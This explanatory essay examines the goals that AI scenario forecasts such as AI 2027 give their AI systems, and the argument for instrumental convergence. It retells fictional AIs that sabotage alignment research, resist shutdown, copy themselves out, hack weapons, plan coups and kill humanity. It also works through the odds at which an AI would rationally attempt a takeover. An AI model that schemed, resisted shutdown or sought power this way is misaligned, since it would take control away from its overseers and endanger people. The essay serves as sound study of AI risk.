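# The goals that AI scenario forecasts assume, and the case for instrumental convergence

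## What a forecast must assume about goals

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes present their forecasts as stories, with dates, companies, governments and AI systems far more capable than today's. In most of these stories, the outcome depends on whether humans keep control of the systems they build. Some continue for decades, until humans and AI systems are settling other planets and stars. To finish such a story, a writer must decide what each party wants. Trends in computing power and research speed help predict what a future system will be able to do, but they give very little idea of what it would want. Several prominent authors assume that it would want as many galaxies as it could get. This assumption rests partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final aims would share some intermediate aims, such as survival,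 resources and power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis.

The goals a forecast gives its AI systems can determine how it ends. In Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AI systems that secretly work against humans, Agent-4 and Deep-2, acquire enough weapons to threaten civilisation. They then negotiate with Elara-3, a system loyal to the United States. Because they care little about Earth and a great deal about everything beyond it, they offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Humanity does well, but it loses three quarters of what it could have had. Veld explains these terms partly by the systems' attitudes to risk. Elara-3 shares the human reluctance to gamble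 everything, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to indifferent about risk and respond more to how much they could gain.

Veld's story would change if Agent-4 had different aims, even if every date, chip and weapon stayed the same. If Agent-4 wanted only to go on doing research in a few data centres, it would gain nothing it wanted from a deal that gave it a quarter of space. If it wanted Earth in particular, it would never offer to leave Earth alone.

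### Stories and probabilities

Veld's story is a scenario forecast. Such a forecast gives a dated, step-by-step account of how AI development could go, which its author offers as plausible or likely. A story can follow only one path at a time, whereas a probability forecast assigns probabilities to many outcomes, such as an event happening in one year or the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that the chance of his own team's scenario coming true in every detail is "extremely small", since each added claim lowers it. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 35%. With twenty such steps, the probability falls to about 12%.

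The year in the title of *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario forecast, was the AI Futures Project team's modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

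Scenario forecasts can look like fiction, policy scenarios or plans, but their purpose is different. Kokotajlo tells them from fiction by what the author is trying to do. Most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, he says, while he was trying to guess what would happen. A columnist in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) nonetheless likened the result to well-researched science fiction. Policy institutes also write scenarios without intending to predict anything. The five in CFG's *The future of AI* range from a new slump in AI progress to an explosive acceleration, so that officials can test a policy against very different futures. Forecasters also write plans, which set out what people should do. One example is the AI Futures Project's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026).

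The goals of AI systems have been forecast both as probabilities and as a single story. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, includes a table in which Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave their credence that various kinds of goal would feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, one of the scenario's fictional AI systems. The credences could add up to more than 100% because several goals can matter at once. For the goal of getting high reward from the training process, the three gave 50%, 5% and 20%. For proxy goals, which were correlated with high reward in training but differ from what the developers meant to teach, they gave 50%, 80% and 50%. This category included a drive to gather resources. The three had worked together for months, yet their credences for the reward goal differed by up to a factor of ten. For the story, Kokotajlo wrote,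 "we had to make a specific choice to depict".

The goals in a scenario forecast, like its date, are therefore just one guess from a wide range of possibilities. People will be able to tell within a few years if the date is wrong, but it could take much longer to correct a wrong guess about what a superintelligent system wants from other galaxies.

### Goals, principles and utility

For a forecaster's purposes, an AI system wants something if saying so helps to predict what the system does, whether or not it feels anything. Kokotajlo calls such aims behavioural goals. He distinguishes them from the goals a system represents internally and the goals it professes, since the three can differ, much as a company's aims and conduct can differ from its mission statement.

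A goal, as he uses the term, is mainly about consequences, especially long-term ones, such as making money, founding a colony on Mars, or bringing about world peace. A principle is about other properties of an action. Honesty is a principle because it concerns whether an action knowingly misleads someone, and promise-keeping is also a principle. The distinction is blurry, but it matters in hard cases. For example, a person whose goal is to maximize the number of kept promises in the world might break one promise to secure five others, while a person with a principle of promise-keeping would not.

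Goals divide into terminal goals, which an agent has for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it has because they help with something else. An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which kind of goal it has. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's researchers cannot tell whether their model has learned honesty as a terminal goal or an instrumental one. The model would tell the truth in ordinary conditions either way, and the difference would appear only when honesty no longer helped it achieve its other goals.

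Economists and philosophers have a standard way to put an agent's preferences into numbers. They assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome, and they weight it by the outcome's probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. The model's ideal agent picks the action with the highest total.

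Suppose that an agent can settle for a certain 40% of some stock of resources, or fight for the whole stock with a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing. On average, fighting brings the larger share. Whether the agent should fight still depends on how its utility rises with its share *x*:

| Preferences | Utility of share *x* | Settle | Fight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
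| Linear | *x* | 0.40 | 0.50 | Fight |
| More is always better, but by less and less | √*x* | 0.63 | 0.50 | Settle |
| Satiable, with enough at 10% | 10 × *x* up to a share of 10%, then 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Settle |

An agent has linear preferences if twice the resources are twice as good for it at any scale, and satiable preferences if a limited amount of resources almost fully satisfies it. An agent is risk-averse if it takes a smaller guaranteed share over a gamble whose average share is the same or larger, as the agents in the last two rows do. The square-root agent would always like more resources, but it will not fight for them at these odds.

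The formula can represent a very wide range of agents. It can represent one that keeps its promises by giving a terrible utility to every outcome in which the agent has broken its word. But Kokotajlo complains that in practice the model encourages people to picture agents that pursue long-term goals and have no principles at all.

Kokotajlo mentions two other features of real agents that the picture tends to obscure. First, some goals are active only in certain contexts. A company that normally pursues only profit might turn to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. It isn't weighing profit against relief all along, because then it would already be giving part of its earnings to disasters elsewhere. Second, goals may be stable only within a normal range of circumstances. Two friends who profess the same values may disagree sharply once a philosophy teacher presents them with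 strange thought experiments. Kokotajlo thinks that some advanced AI systems may likewise behave consistently in situations like those of their training, and unpredictably, though still competently, in very different ones. Dividing the universe would be very different from training, so a forecaster who is right about what a system wants in its ordinary work could still be wrong about what it would want then.

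### Four claims inside one assumption

The assumption that every powerful agent would maximise its resources across space is really four claims:

1. The agent pursues long-run outcomes.
2. More resources always serve it.
3. Distant and late resources count like near ones.
4. No principle stops it from taking them.

Each can fail while the others hold, and familiar people show how.

A capable employee whose goal is to close the accounts by Friday might benefit from a larger budget, but she has no reason to seek power that lasts beyond the end of the week. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues that a similar condition applies to AI systems. To seek power in the way that worries people, a system must care at least a little about the results of its actions, over a period long enough both to gain the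 power and to use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have the time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimise over unlimited periods, but he expects demand for fairly long ones, as when a client asks a system to help a company grow over five years. A developer could also create an unlimited horizon by accident, for example if a system took "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future.

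The second claim fails for a person who has enough. A retired teacher with a paid-off house and a good pension may care deeply about the long run, including her grandchildren and the state of the rivers, and still see little use for a second fortune. The weak version of the claim is that more is always at least slightly better, which is true of the square-root agent in the table. The strong version, which AI scenarios often need, is that preferences are linear in resources. Which version a forecast needs depends on how difficult and risky the resources are to acquire. As Carlsmith points out, a system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes would need to see only some advantage in doing so over its best alternative. If there is a serious chance of defeat, a slight preference for more may not be enough reason to try.

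A farmer attached to one valley is an exception to the third claim. He would buy every field that borders his own, and he plans for his great-grandchildren, but he would not swap ten acres at home for a thousand on another continent. An agent may also place little value on distant resources because they take so long to reach. Suppose that an agent values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait. Resources a thousand years away are then worth less than a twenty-thousandth of what they would be worth now. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so reaching it would take at least that many years, and such an agent would place almost no value on other galaxies.

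This claim gets less attention than the others, perhaps because most writing on AI risk concerns power on Earth, where it hardly matters. It matters much more in scenarios that extend to other stars. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that the usual argument does not directly support the idea that AI systems will care about the entire future of everything within reach, unless humans train them to. One reply there is that developers will train systems to care about the law, common-sense ethics and avoiding harm, and that these concerns are at least partly without an end date. That is a fair reason to expect systems to care about the distant future, but it does less to show that a system would want matter in other galaxies for its own use, since a concern to avoid harm can as easily be a reason to leave things alone.

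A man who keeps a promise is a counterexample to the fourth claim. He has agreed to split an inheritance equally with his sister, then finds he could keep all of it without her knowing. He would like the money, would invest it for decades, and does not mind where it is, but he still pays her half. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her current job, how she feels about what she would have to do to get the money, how likely she is to succeed, and how much she would mind failing. He calls her reluctance about the means an inhibition.

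However, Carlsmith warns that a system with many routes to power may well find one that its inhibitions do not rule out. A rule against taking things without consent would rule out far more than a rule against lying, which would not prevent an openly declared conquest. A forecaster who assumes an AI system has principles must therefore specify which ones, and how they apply to places that nobody owns.

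### Wanting resources and wanting all of them

The word "resource-seeking" can cover three different states of mind. A charity director who raises money to vaccinate a district wants the money as a means, and would stop asking for it if someone gave her the vaccines. A coin collector wants coins for their own sake and would accept no substitute, but he may be content once his cabinet is full. An agent can also want all the resources there are, even if it values them only as a means. For example, a machine whose only terminal goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use every star as a power source.

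An AI system might come to resemble the collector. Kokotajlo suggests that because accumulating resources is so often useful in training, a system might develop a drive to accumulate them as a terminal goal. This would be a terminalised instrumental goal, one that began as a means and that training turned into an end. Such a drive could still be narrow or broad. A system that learned it while managing computing budgets might want more processors in the data centres it runs, or more of any resource anywhere.

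## The goals given to AIs and governments in published scenarios

*AI 2027* follows a drive of this kind through three generations of AI systems. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 and set most of it inside OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain presses ahead, and within three years an AI system has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains control of its AI, and an American system and a Chinese one later divide space between them.

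### How Agent-4 comes to want more

OpenBrain sets out how its AI should behave in a document called the Spec. The Spec combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific rules. OpenBrain trains its models on the Spec but cannot look inside them to check what they have learned.

Agent-3 is first trained to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and at this stage the training works. OpenBrain then trains it on long, difficult tasks, and the rewards for success gradually distort what it learned before. It stops counting convenient turns of phrase as lies. Its priorities also shift, so that it accepts outright lies when a task requires them. It picks up habits that help with almost any task, like gathering information, accumulating resources and flattering people. At first it does these things in order to be a better assistant.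 But working back to that reason every time takes computation, and the reason sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and the instrumental goals become terminal ones.

Agent-3 mostly follows instructions and tries to look good to its overseers. It gives little thought to its long-term goals and doesn't plot against anyone. The AI Futures Project likens it to the many people who keep their heads down and do their jobs.

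Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more training. Its main drives are practical, such as writing code that works, spotting problems quickly and budgeting computing power. It also has less explicit drives towards curiosity, knowledge and power, where "power" means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In technical work, that often means getting more chips, but Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in the scenario's notes that the drive could extend to gaining power in the usual sense.

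In AI 2027, the collective of 300,000 Agent-4 copies minds being shut down, although an individual copy does not, since OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this as they would explain the same tendency in companies and bureaucracies. Survival and growth help an organisation with everything else it wants, and organisations that neglect them tend to lose out to rivals. The first reason is instrumental convergence, and the second is a separate argument about competition.

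By this point, Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning it has long-term goals that conflict with its developer's and knowingly works against the developer to achieve them. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most humans care about the preferences of insects. Kokotajlo and Lifland single out this last point as uncertain, and say a system like Agent-4 could quite plausibly care about people to some extent.

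### Where the goals change the plot

Agent-4's goals first affect events in September 2027, when OpenBrain is using it for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems want what their developers intend. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of this research that might expose it, and plans to align its successor to itself instead of to the Spec. It does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next system as long as it looks trustworthy, and escaping would add risk for little gain. Agent-3's tests find signs of the sabotage, but no proof.

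In AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide in October whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 has the same goals in both endings, so the outcome depends on whether two committee members are more afraid of China or of Agent-4.

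If the race continues, Agent-4 next has to choose its successor's goals, but it is unsure of its own. Like humans, it has a sprawling collection of drives, and it cannot tell which are its real goals and which are urges it would rather not have. It puts the question off and builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. The collective can then keep growing in whatever way it eventually decides on.

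AI 2027 relies most directly on instrumental convergence when Agent-4 seeks resources before settling on a goal. Resources help with so many goals that even an undecided agent has a reason to collect them. But the argument doesn't establish how much the agent will eventually need. If Agent-4 had concluded that it mainly liked writing fast code, a few well-defended data centres might have been enough. AI 2027 rules out this possibility by making growth one of the things Agent-4 already wants. The scenario also shifts from Agent-4, a jumble of competing drives, to Agent-5, which pursues its aim very efficiently and is much closer to the ideal agent of the expected utility formula.

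Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but humans might still manage to unplug it, so it spends the following years winning their trust. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, whereas a failed coup might let humans stop it permanently. An agent would reason this way only if it cared about the very distant future and valued faraway galaxies almost as much as nearby ones. An agent that mainly wanted interesting research to do over the next year would have little reason to attempt a coup or wait for a safer chance, because OpenBrain already gives it plenty of that research.

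DeepCent's AI guesses what Agent-5 is up to, because it would do the same. Their goals differ somewhat, but both prefer a compromise to a fight. In 2029, the American and Chinese governments agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs while supposedly wanting both countries to flourish. Robot factories spread until people are in their way, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035, it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun, and laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth.

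A desire for resources does not by itself explain the killing of people in the race ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that if Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve Earth and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The same would hold if people were special to it. The race ending therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Agent-4 hardly cares about people at all, which the scenario's authors flagged as uncertain. It also depends on Agent-4 and its successors having no principle against killing people.

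### The slowdown ending and its bargain

In the other branch, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models that reason in plain English, so that people can follow their thinking. By April 2028, it has Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human and has properly learned the Spec. DeepCent is desperate to keep up and settles for a cheaper approach to alignment, and its superhuman system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned.

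In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants power, computing resources, and the sorts of information that helped it solve tasks during training. It would like to do research for ever and gradually colonise the stars to supply itself. Since Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of space's resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth, so it agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few per cent of space. The two systems don't trust each other, so they design an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, and chips that can run only Consensus-1.

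The misaligned AIs in the two endings have similar goals but treat Earth very differently. They cover it with factories in the ending where nobody can resist them, but give it away in the one where others can. Both actions are consistent with indifference to Earth, so a forecaster would need to know how strong such a system's opponents were, as well as its goals, to predict which it would take.

The American side of the bargain is odder, because it began as an AI's prediction of what its owners would want later. Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 that its American masters are not yet ambitious enough to realise their destiny, but that one day it will help them fill the universe with utopian colonies. The President has so far been trying to defeat China, and the committee that controls Safer-4 has mostly avoided the question of whose interests it should serve, including whether to serve all humans or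 just Americans. Safer-4 reports the deal honestly to the White House, which accepts it, though no one there had asked for a claim to other galaxies.

### Veld's scenario

Veld started from *AI 2027* and made two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when OpenBrain is about to shut it down. He also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI systems' persuasiveness more important to the plot.

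His Agent-4 has long-term goals that conflict with those of humans, but he hardly says what they are. It has "grand ambitions", and at the end it is terraforming planets for its "own alien pursuits". *AI 2027* describes Agent-4's drives at length, yet both versions of the system want a large share of space from a bargain. The plot only requires a misaligned AI to want resources.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In China, it allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and helps it become Deep-2. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's system, to test each other's alignment, then shuts Agent-4 down. By November 2027, Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world. It publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments.

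Over a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, accept Agent-4's help because they fear that the United States will leave them permanently dependent, and they don't believe that an American offer of computing power would change that. Agent-4 also reminds some of their leaders that it could be useful for personal and political gain. In return, it gets access to their data centres and, partly by hacking, to their weapons. Agent-4 thinks it could achieve its ambitions either through takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans, or through a deal with humans that secures it resources in the future. Access to national armies improves its prospects in both cases.

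Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting wouldn't improve the odds, because the United States has far more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 much more capable than they are. They therefore try to provoke a wider war. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones, but the United States, advised by Elara-3, keeps its retaliation limited. The two AIs then approach Elara-3 and make their deal to divide space. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

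None of the parties can rely on the others' word. Veld writes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would do best, even with each other, to cooperate while it benefited them and defect as soon as one of them could seize power alone. The three systems solve this by designing another Consensus-1, modelled on the one in *AI 2027*. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips before it can enforce anything, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power so that no one can secretly train a stronger system. These governments believe they are enforcing an arms control treaty. Only the top of the US government knows that Consensus-1 will also enforce the division of space.

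Agent-4 and Deep-2 would not need the enforcer if they kept promises on principle, but they do not. Veld notes that they disregard the law, honesty and human approval, which gives them an advantage in propaganda and many other areas.

### Different attitudes to risk

Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they ask for and get more than their strength would justify. This is partly because the parties see risk differently. In a footnote, Veld describes the two systems as "more 'risk-neutral' than most humans" in this situation. A fully risk-neutral agent judges a gamble only by its average result.

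He gives two reasons. First, the AIs recognise that settling for survival would not work for long, because the United States would eventually outcompete them and make them irrelevant. Humans see this less clearly in their own case, because they fear immediate destruction and hope for a place in an American-led future. Second, the AIs are more scope-sensitive than humans, meaning the value they place on a prize keeps rising with its size. They would risk annihilation for control of the world, and eventually of entire galaxies, because the prize is so large.

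The point about being outcompeted does not really depend on attitudes to risk, since even a very cautious agent might gamble if it expected to lose everything by waiting. Agent-4 would have a reason to fight in 2027 even if it wanted only a few data centres, provided it thought the United States would take them away. Scope sensitivity, by contrast, is an assumption about goals. It gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 nearly linear preferences, and Veld does not derive it from anything in their training.

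Because Elara-3 is aligned, it is as risk-averse as the humans it represents and objects to war for the death and destruction it would cause. An AI that shares its owners' caution and horror of war will make concessions to an opponent that has neither, even a weaker one.

### Does everyone maximise?

A sceptic might say that all the agents in these scenarios simply maximise their resources. The table shows how the four claims apply to the main parties. In the last column, "yes" means the scenario gives the party no principle that would stop it from taking resources.

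| Party | Pursues long-run outcomes | More resources always serve it | Distant resources count like near ones | No principle stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3, *AI 2027* | Hardly | Has a drive to gather them; limit unstated | Unstated | Partly: it mostly follows instructions |
| Agent-4, *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Implied by the race ending | Yes |
| Agent-5, *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
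| DeepCent-2, slowdown ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-4, slowdown ending | Yes, for the US | Yes, for the US | Yes | Partly: it is honest with the White House |
| Agent-4 and Deep-2, Veld | Yes | Yes, nearly linear | Yes | Yes |
| Elara-3, Veld | Yes, for the US | Yes, but it is risk-averse | Enough to bargain over | Partly: it is honest and averse to killing |
| US government, both scenarios | Partly: it wants lasting leadership | Wants more than China has | No sign of it | Partly: law, elections and allies restrain it |
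| Chinese government, both scenarios | Partly: it wants to survive and keep up | Wants not to fall behind | No sign of it | Unstated |

It is too strong to say that the AIs and governments in these scenarios want as much as possible. Agent-3 barely has long-run goals, and Elara-3 accepts a smaller share to avoid a gamble. The governments want to be ahead of each other, or at least not far behind, which is a different aim. A government that cared only about its lead would be as happy to have two star systems when its rival had one as to have two galaxies when its rival had one.

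It is more accurate to say that every superhuman system in the table values distant space enough to bargain or fight for it, either for itself or for its owners. None would be satisfied with a planet or a solar system. Alignment changes whom a system collects resources for, what it will do to get them, and how much risk it will take, but it doesn't reduce the amount of space the system has a use for. Elara-3's honesty and dislike of killing, for example, restrain it on Earth but give it no reason to leave an uninhabited galaxy alone.

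Both bargains depend on this shared interest. If DeepCent-2 had wanted only a large research station on Mars, Safer-4 could have satisfied it by giving up very little. If the Americans had wanted only Earth and its neighbourhood, they could have given the rest away and lost nothing they valued. Neither deal requires linear preferences. Agents that value each extra galaxy a little less than the last would still bargain over galaxies, as long as they had uses for more of them. Veld judges the result by the same standard when he writes that the deal leaves humanity "forever foreclosed from three-fourths of its potential", which treats humanity's potential as proportional to the space it controls.

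### How literally to take the details

The AI Futures Project says that it aimed for predictive accuracy and that it had set itself an impossible task. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Until the end of 2026, its scenario mainly extends trends in computing power and test scores. After that, the team relies more on judgement, and by October 2027 it is guessing at the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The team says the literature has no consensus on AI goals. It explored many other branches of the story and is not particularly attached to this one.

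The race ending is closer to a prediction than the slowdown ending. The team wrote the race ending first, one period at a time, without aiming at a particular result. It then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route to an outcome in which humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland recall that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The team recommends neither ending and admits that the slowdown relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment. The bargain with DeepCent-2 comes from the slowdown ending, so it is weaker evidence of what the team expected.

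Veld says that the events of his scenario are what he thinks is most likely to happen, except for the success of the deal. He thought it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and he followed the branch where it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the scenario's events, and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

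He was also surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending. He tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he does not know whether the resemblance reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a failure of his imagination. Two people helped shape both scenarios, so the resemblance is little independent evidence that powerful AIs would end up dividing space.

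### Stories with other assumptions

Some critics of *AI 2027* do not object to the goals it gives its AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where one of the scenario's authors used to work, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review that considers the scenario too hopeful. The reviewer calls the race ending the only realistic path and sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Anyone who finds the race ending realistic presumably also accepts its portrayal of an AI that keeps expanding and has no use for people.

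Authors can also write a scenario without such an AI, or one in which nobody is allowed to build it too soon. The AI Futures Project has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as what the team thinks should happen. The plan requires a deal between the United States and China, so it depends first on what the two governments want.

One scenario in *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead changes what AI can do. Developers run out of high-quality internet data, and AI-generated data is an expensive and ineffective substitute. Capabilities stop improving despite enormous increases in computing power. Investment stalls, and by 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities.

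CFG gives this world two possible endings in 2029. In "A bright winter", slower and more decentralised AI brings resilience and wider access. In "Decentralised mayhem", open systems get out of control, cyberattacks multiply, trust breaks down and a backlash follows. Neither ending requires an AI with long-term goals. Human attackers could do the damage in "Decentralised mayhem" with freely available tools, for ordinary motives such as money or revenge.

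## The argument for instrumental convergence and its critics

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-4 aims to survive and grow because doing so helps with nearly everything else. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), against the idea that an AI system with harmless goals would be harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His original argument was therefore about defaults, and it allowed that designers could build a system without these drives.

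Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any terminal goal. If so, a forecaster can't infer a superintelligent system's goals from its intelligence. The forecaster could still ask what goal its designers meant to give it or, if they had copied a human brain, what that human wanted. Failing that, the forecaster can look for things that would help with almost any goal. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's terminal goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it survives, keeps that goal, thinks faster, and has better machines and more energy to run them.

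Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to, and an AI system could likewise gather resources as a means to an end.

### When more resources are worth having

Bostrom argues that an AI system could have reason to keep acquiring resources, even if it had no peers and so no use for the status that people often seek through wealth. Though it might seem to need only the computers that run its mind, advanced technology could let it turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. He adds that distant resources would become very easy to obtain. A single successful launch of a probe that could copy itself from local material would open up much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify sending the probe.

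He applies this to goals that look modest. A system whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then go on using resources to check the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. A system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to calculate how best to run and defend the planet. On this reasoning, the farmer who loves one valley might accept a continent to protect it, but only if he had to give up almost nothing and did not have to fight for it.

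Bostrom also argues that an agent that discounts the future would keep expanding, because the present value of the resources needed to launch a probe in the far future shrinks at the same rate as the present value of the benefit. This argument works for short trips. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in about forty years, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, the benefit would lose about a third of its value by then. The argument fails for other galaxies, because the agent uses resources at launch and waits far too long for the return.

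The full argument for unlimited acquisition has these steps:

1. The agent has a terminal goal that concerns outcomes well into the future. (This is the claim that it pursues long-run outcomes.)
2. With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any such goal.
3. However much the agent has, more would still help a little, if only by paying for further checks and defences. (This is the weak version of the claim that more resources always serve it.)
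4. Distant resources are so cheap that the benefit justifies the cost. (This needs the claim that distant and late resources count like near ones, or at least that their value does not vanish.)
5. No rival makes the taking too dangerous, and nothing else the agent values counts against it. (The second half is the claim that no principle stops it.)
6. The agent is intelligent enough to see this and acts on the balance of its reasons.
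7. Therefore, the agent tries to acquire resources without limit.

Bostrom argues directly for steps 2 to 4. He secures steps 1 and 5 mostly by choosing cases in which agents want things like digits of pi and have no conflicting values. His boldest conclusion concerns a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He says that agents without technology that requires few resources may not find expansion worthwhile, that a late starter may find everything already taken, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands. He also allows that a singleton might choose not to develop some technology because of a terminal value or a binding commitment.

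### Three theses under one name

People use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength:

- **Weak:** resources are useful for most goals.
- **Middle:** most agents have some reason to acquire them.
- **Strong:** such agents will in fact seek control of everything.

Bostrom's definition makes two claims, that certain things would help an agent and that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that later writers often state only the first claim and assume or argue that the second follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

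An agent with no scruples could reach the same decision. Suppose that an AI system wants to solve as many as possible of 1,000 open problems in mathematics. With the computers it has, it expects to solve 600. With every computer in the world, it would solve 900. More computers would help, so it has a reason to ask its owners for another rack of servers if they might agree. But suppose that an attempt to seize all the world's computers has a 50% chance of success, and that if it failed, the owners would delete the system before it had solved anything. The attempt would then yield 450 problems on average, fewer than the 600 the system expects to solve by carrying on with its work. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Months spent plotting would raise that threshold, and a rival system that wanted the same computers would lower the chance of success.

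The threshold also depends on what happens if the system does nothing. If its owners were going to switch it off after 90 problems, any chance of success above 10% would be enough, even though its goal would be the same.

### What a catastrophe would also require

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) places instrumental convergence inside a longer argument and gives each premise a probability. As Thorstad restates them, the premises are that by 2070:

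1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

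*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) explains that "powerful" systems here must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Instrumental convergence mainly supports premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith claims only that a system with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". He needs a separate premise to get from some systems seeking power to humanity losing it.

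None of Carlsmith's six premises is about space. Humanity could lose power to a system whose goals involved only the Earth, or required controlling it for only fifty years. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that AI systems would have any use for other galaxies.

Thorstad objects to the premise about alignment. He points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned but would not cause a catastrophe. The argument works only if systems care far too little about humans losing power, or want something else so much that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad doubts that training errors will be that large, partly because language models already understand morality quite well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the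 research. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is mainly evidence of the goals it states, which may differ from the goals that guide its behaviour.

### From useful to worth pursuing

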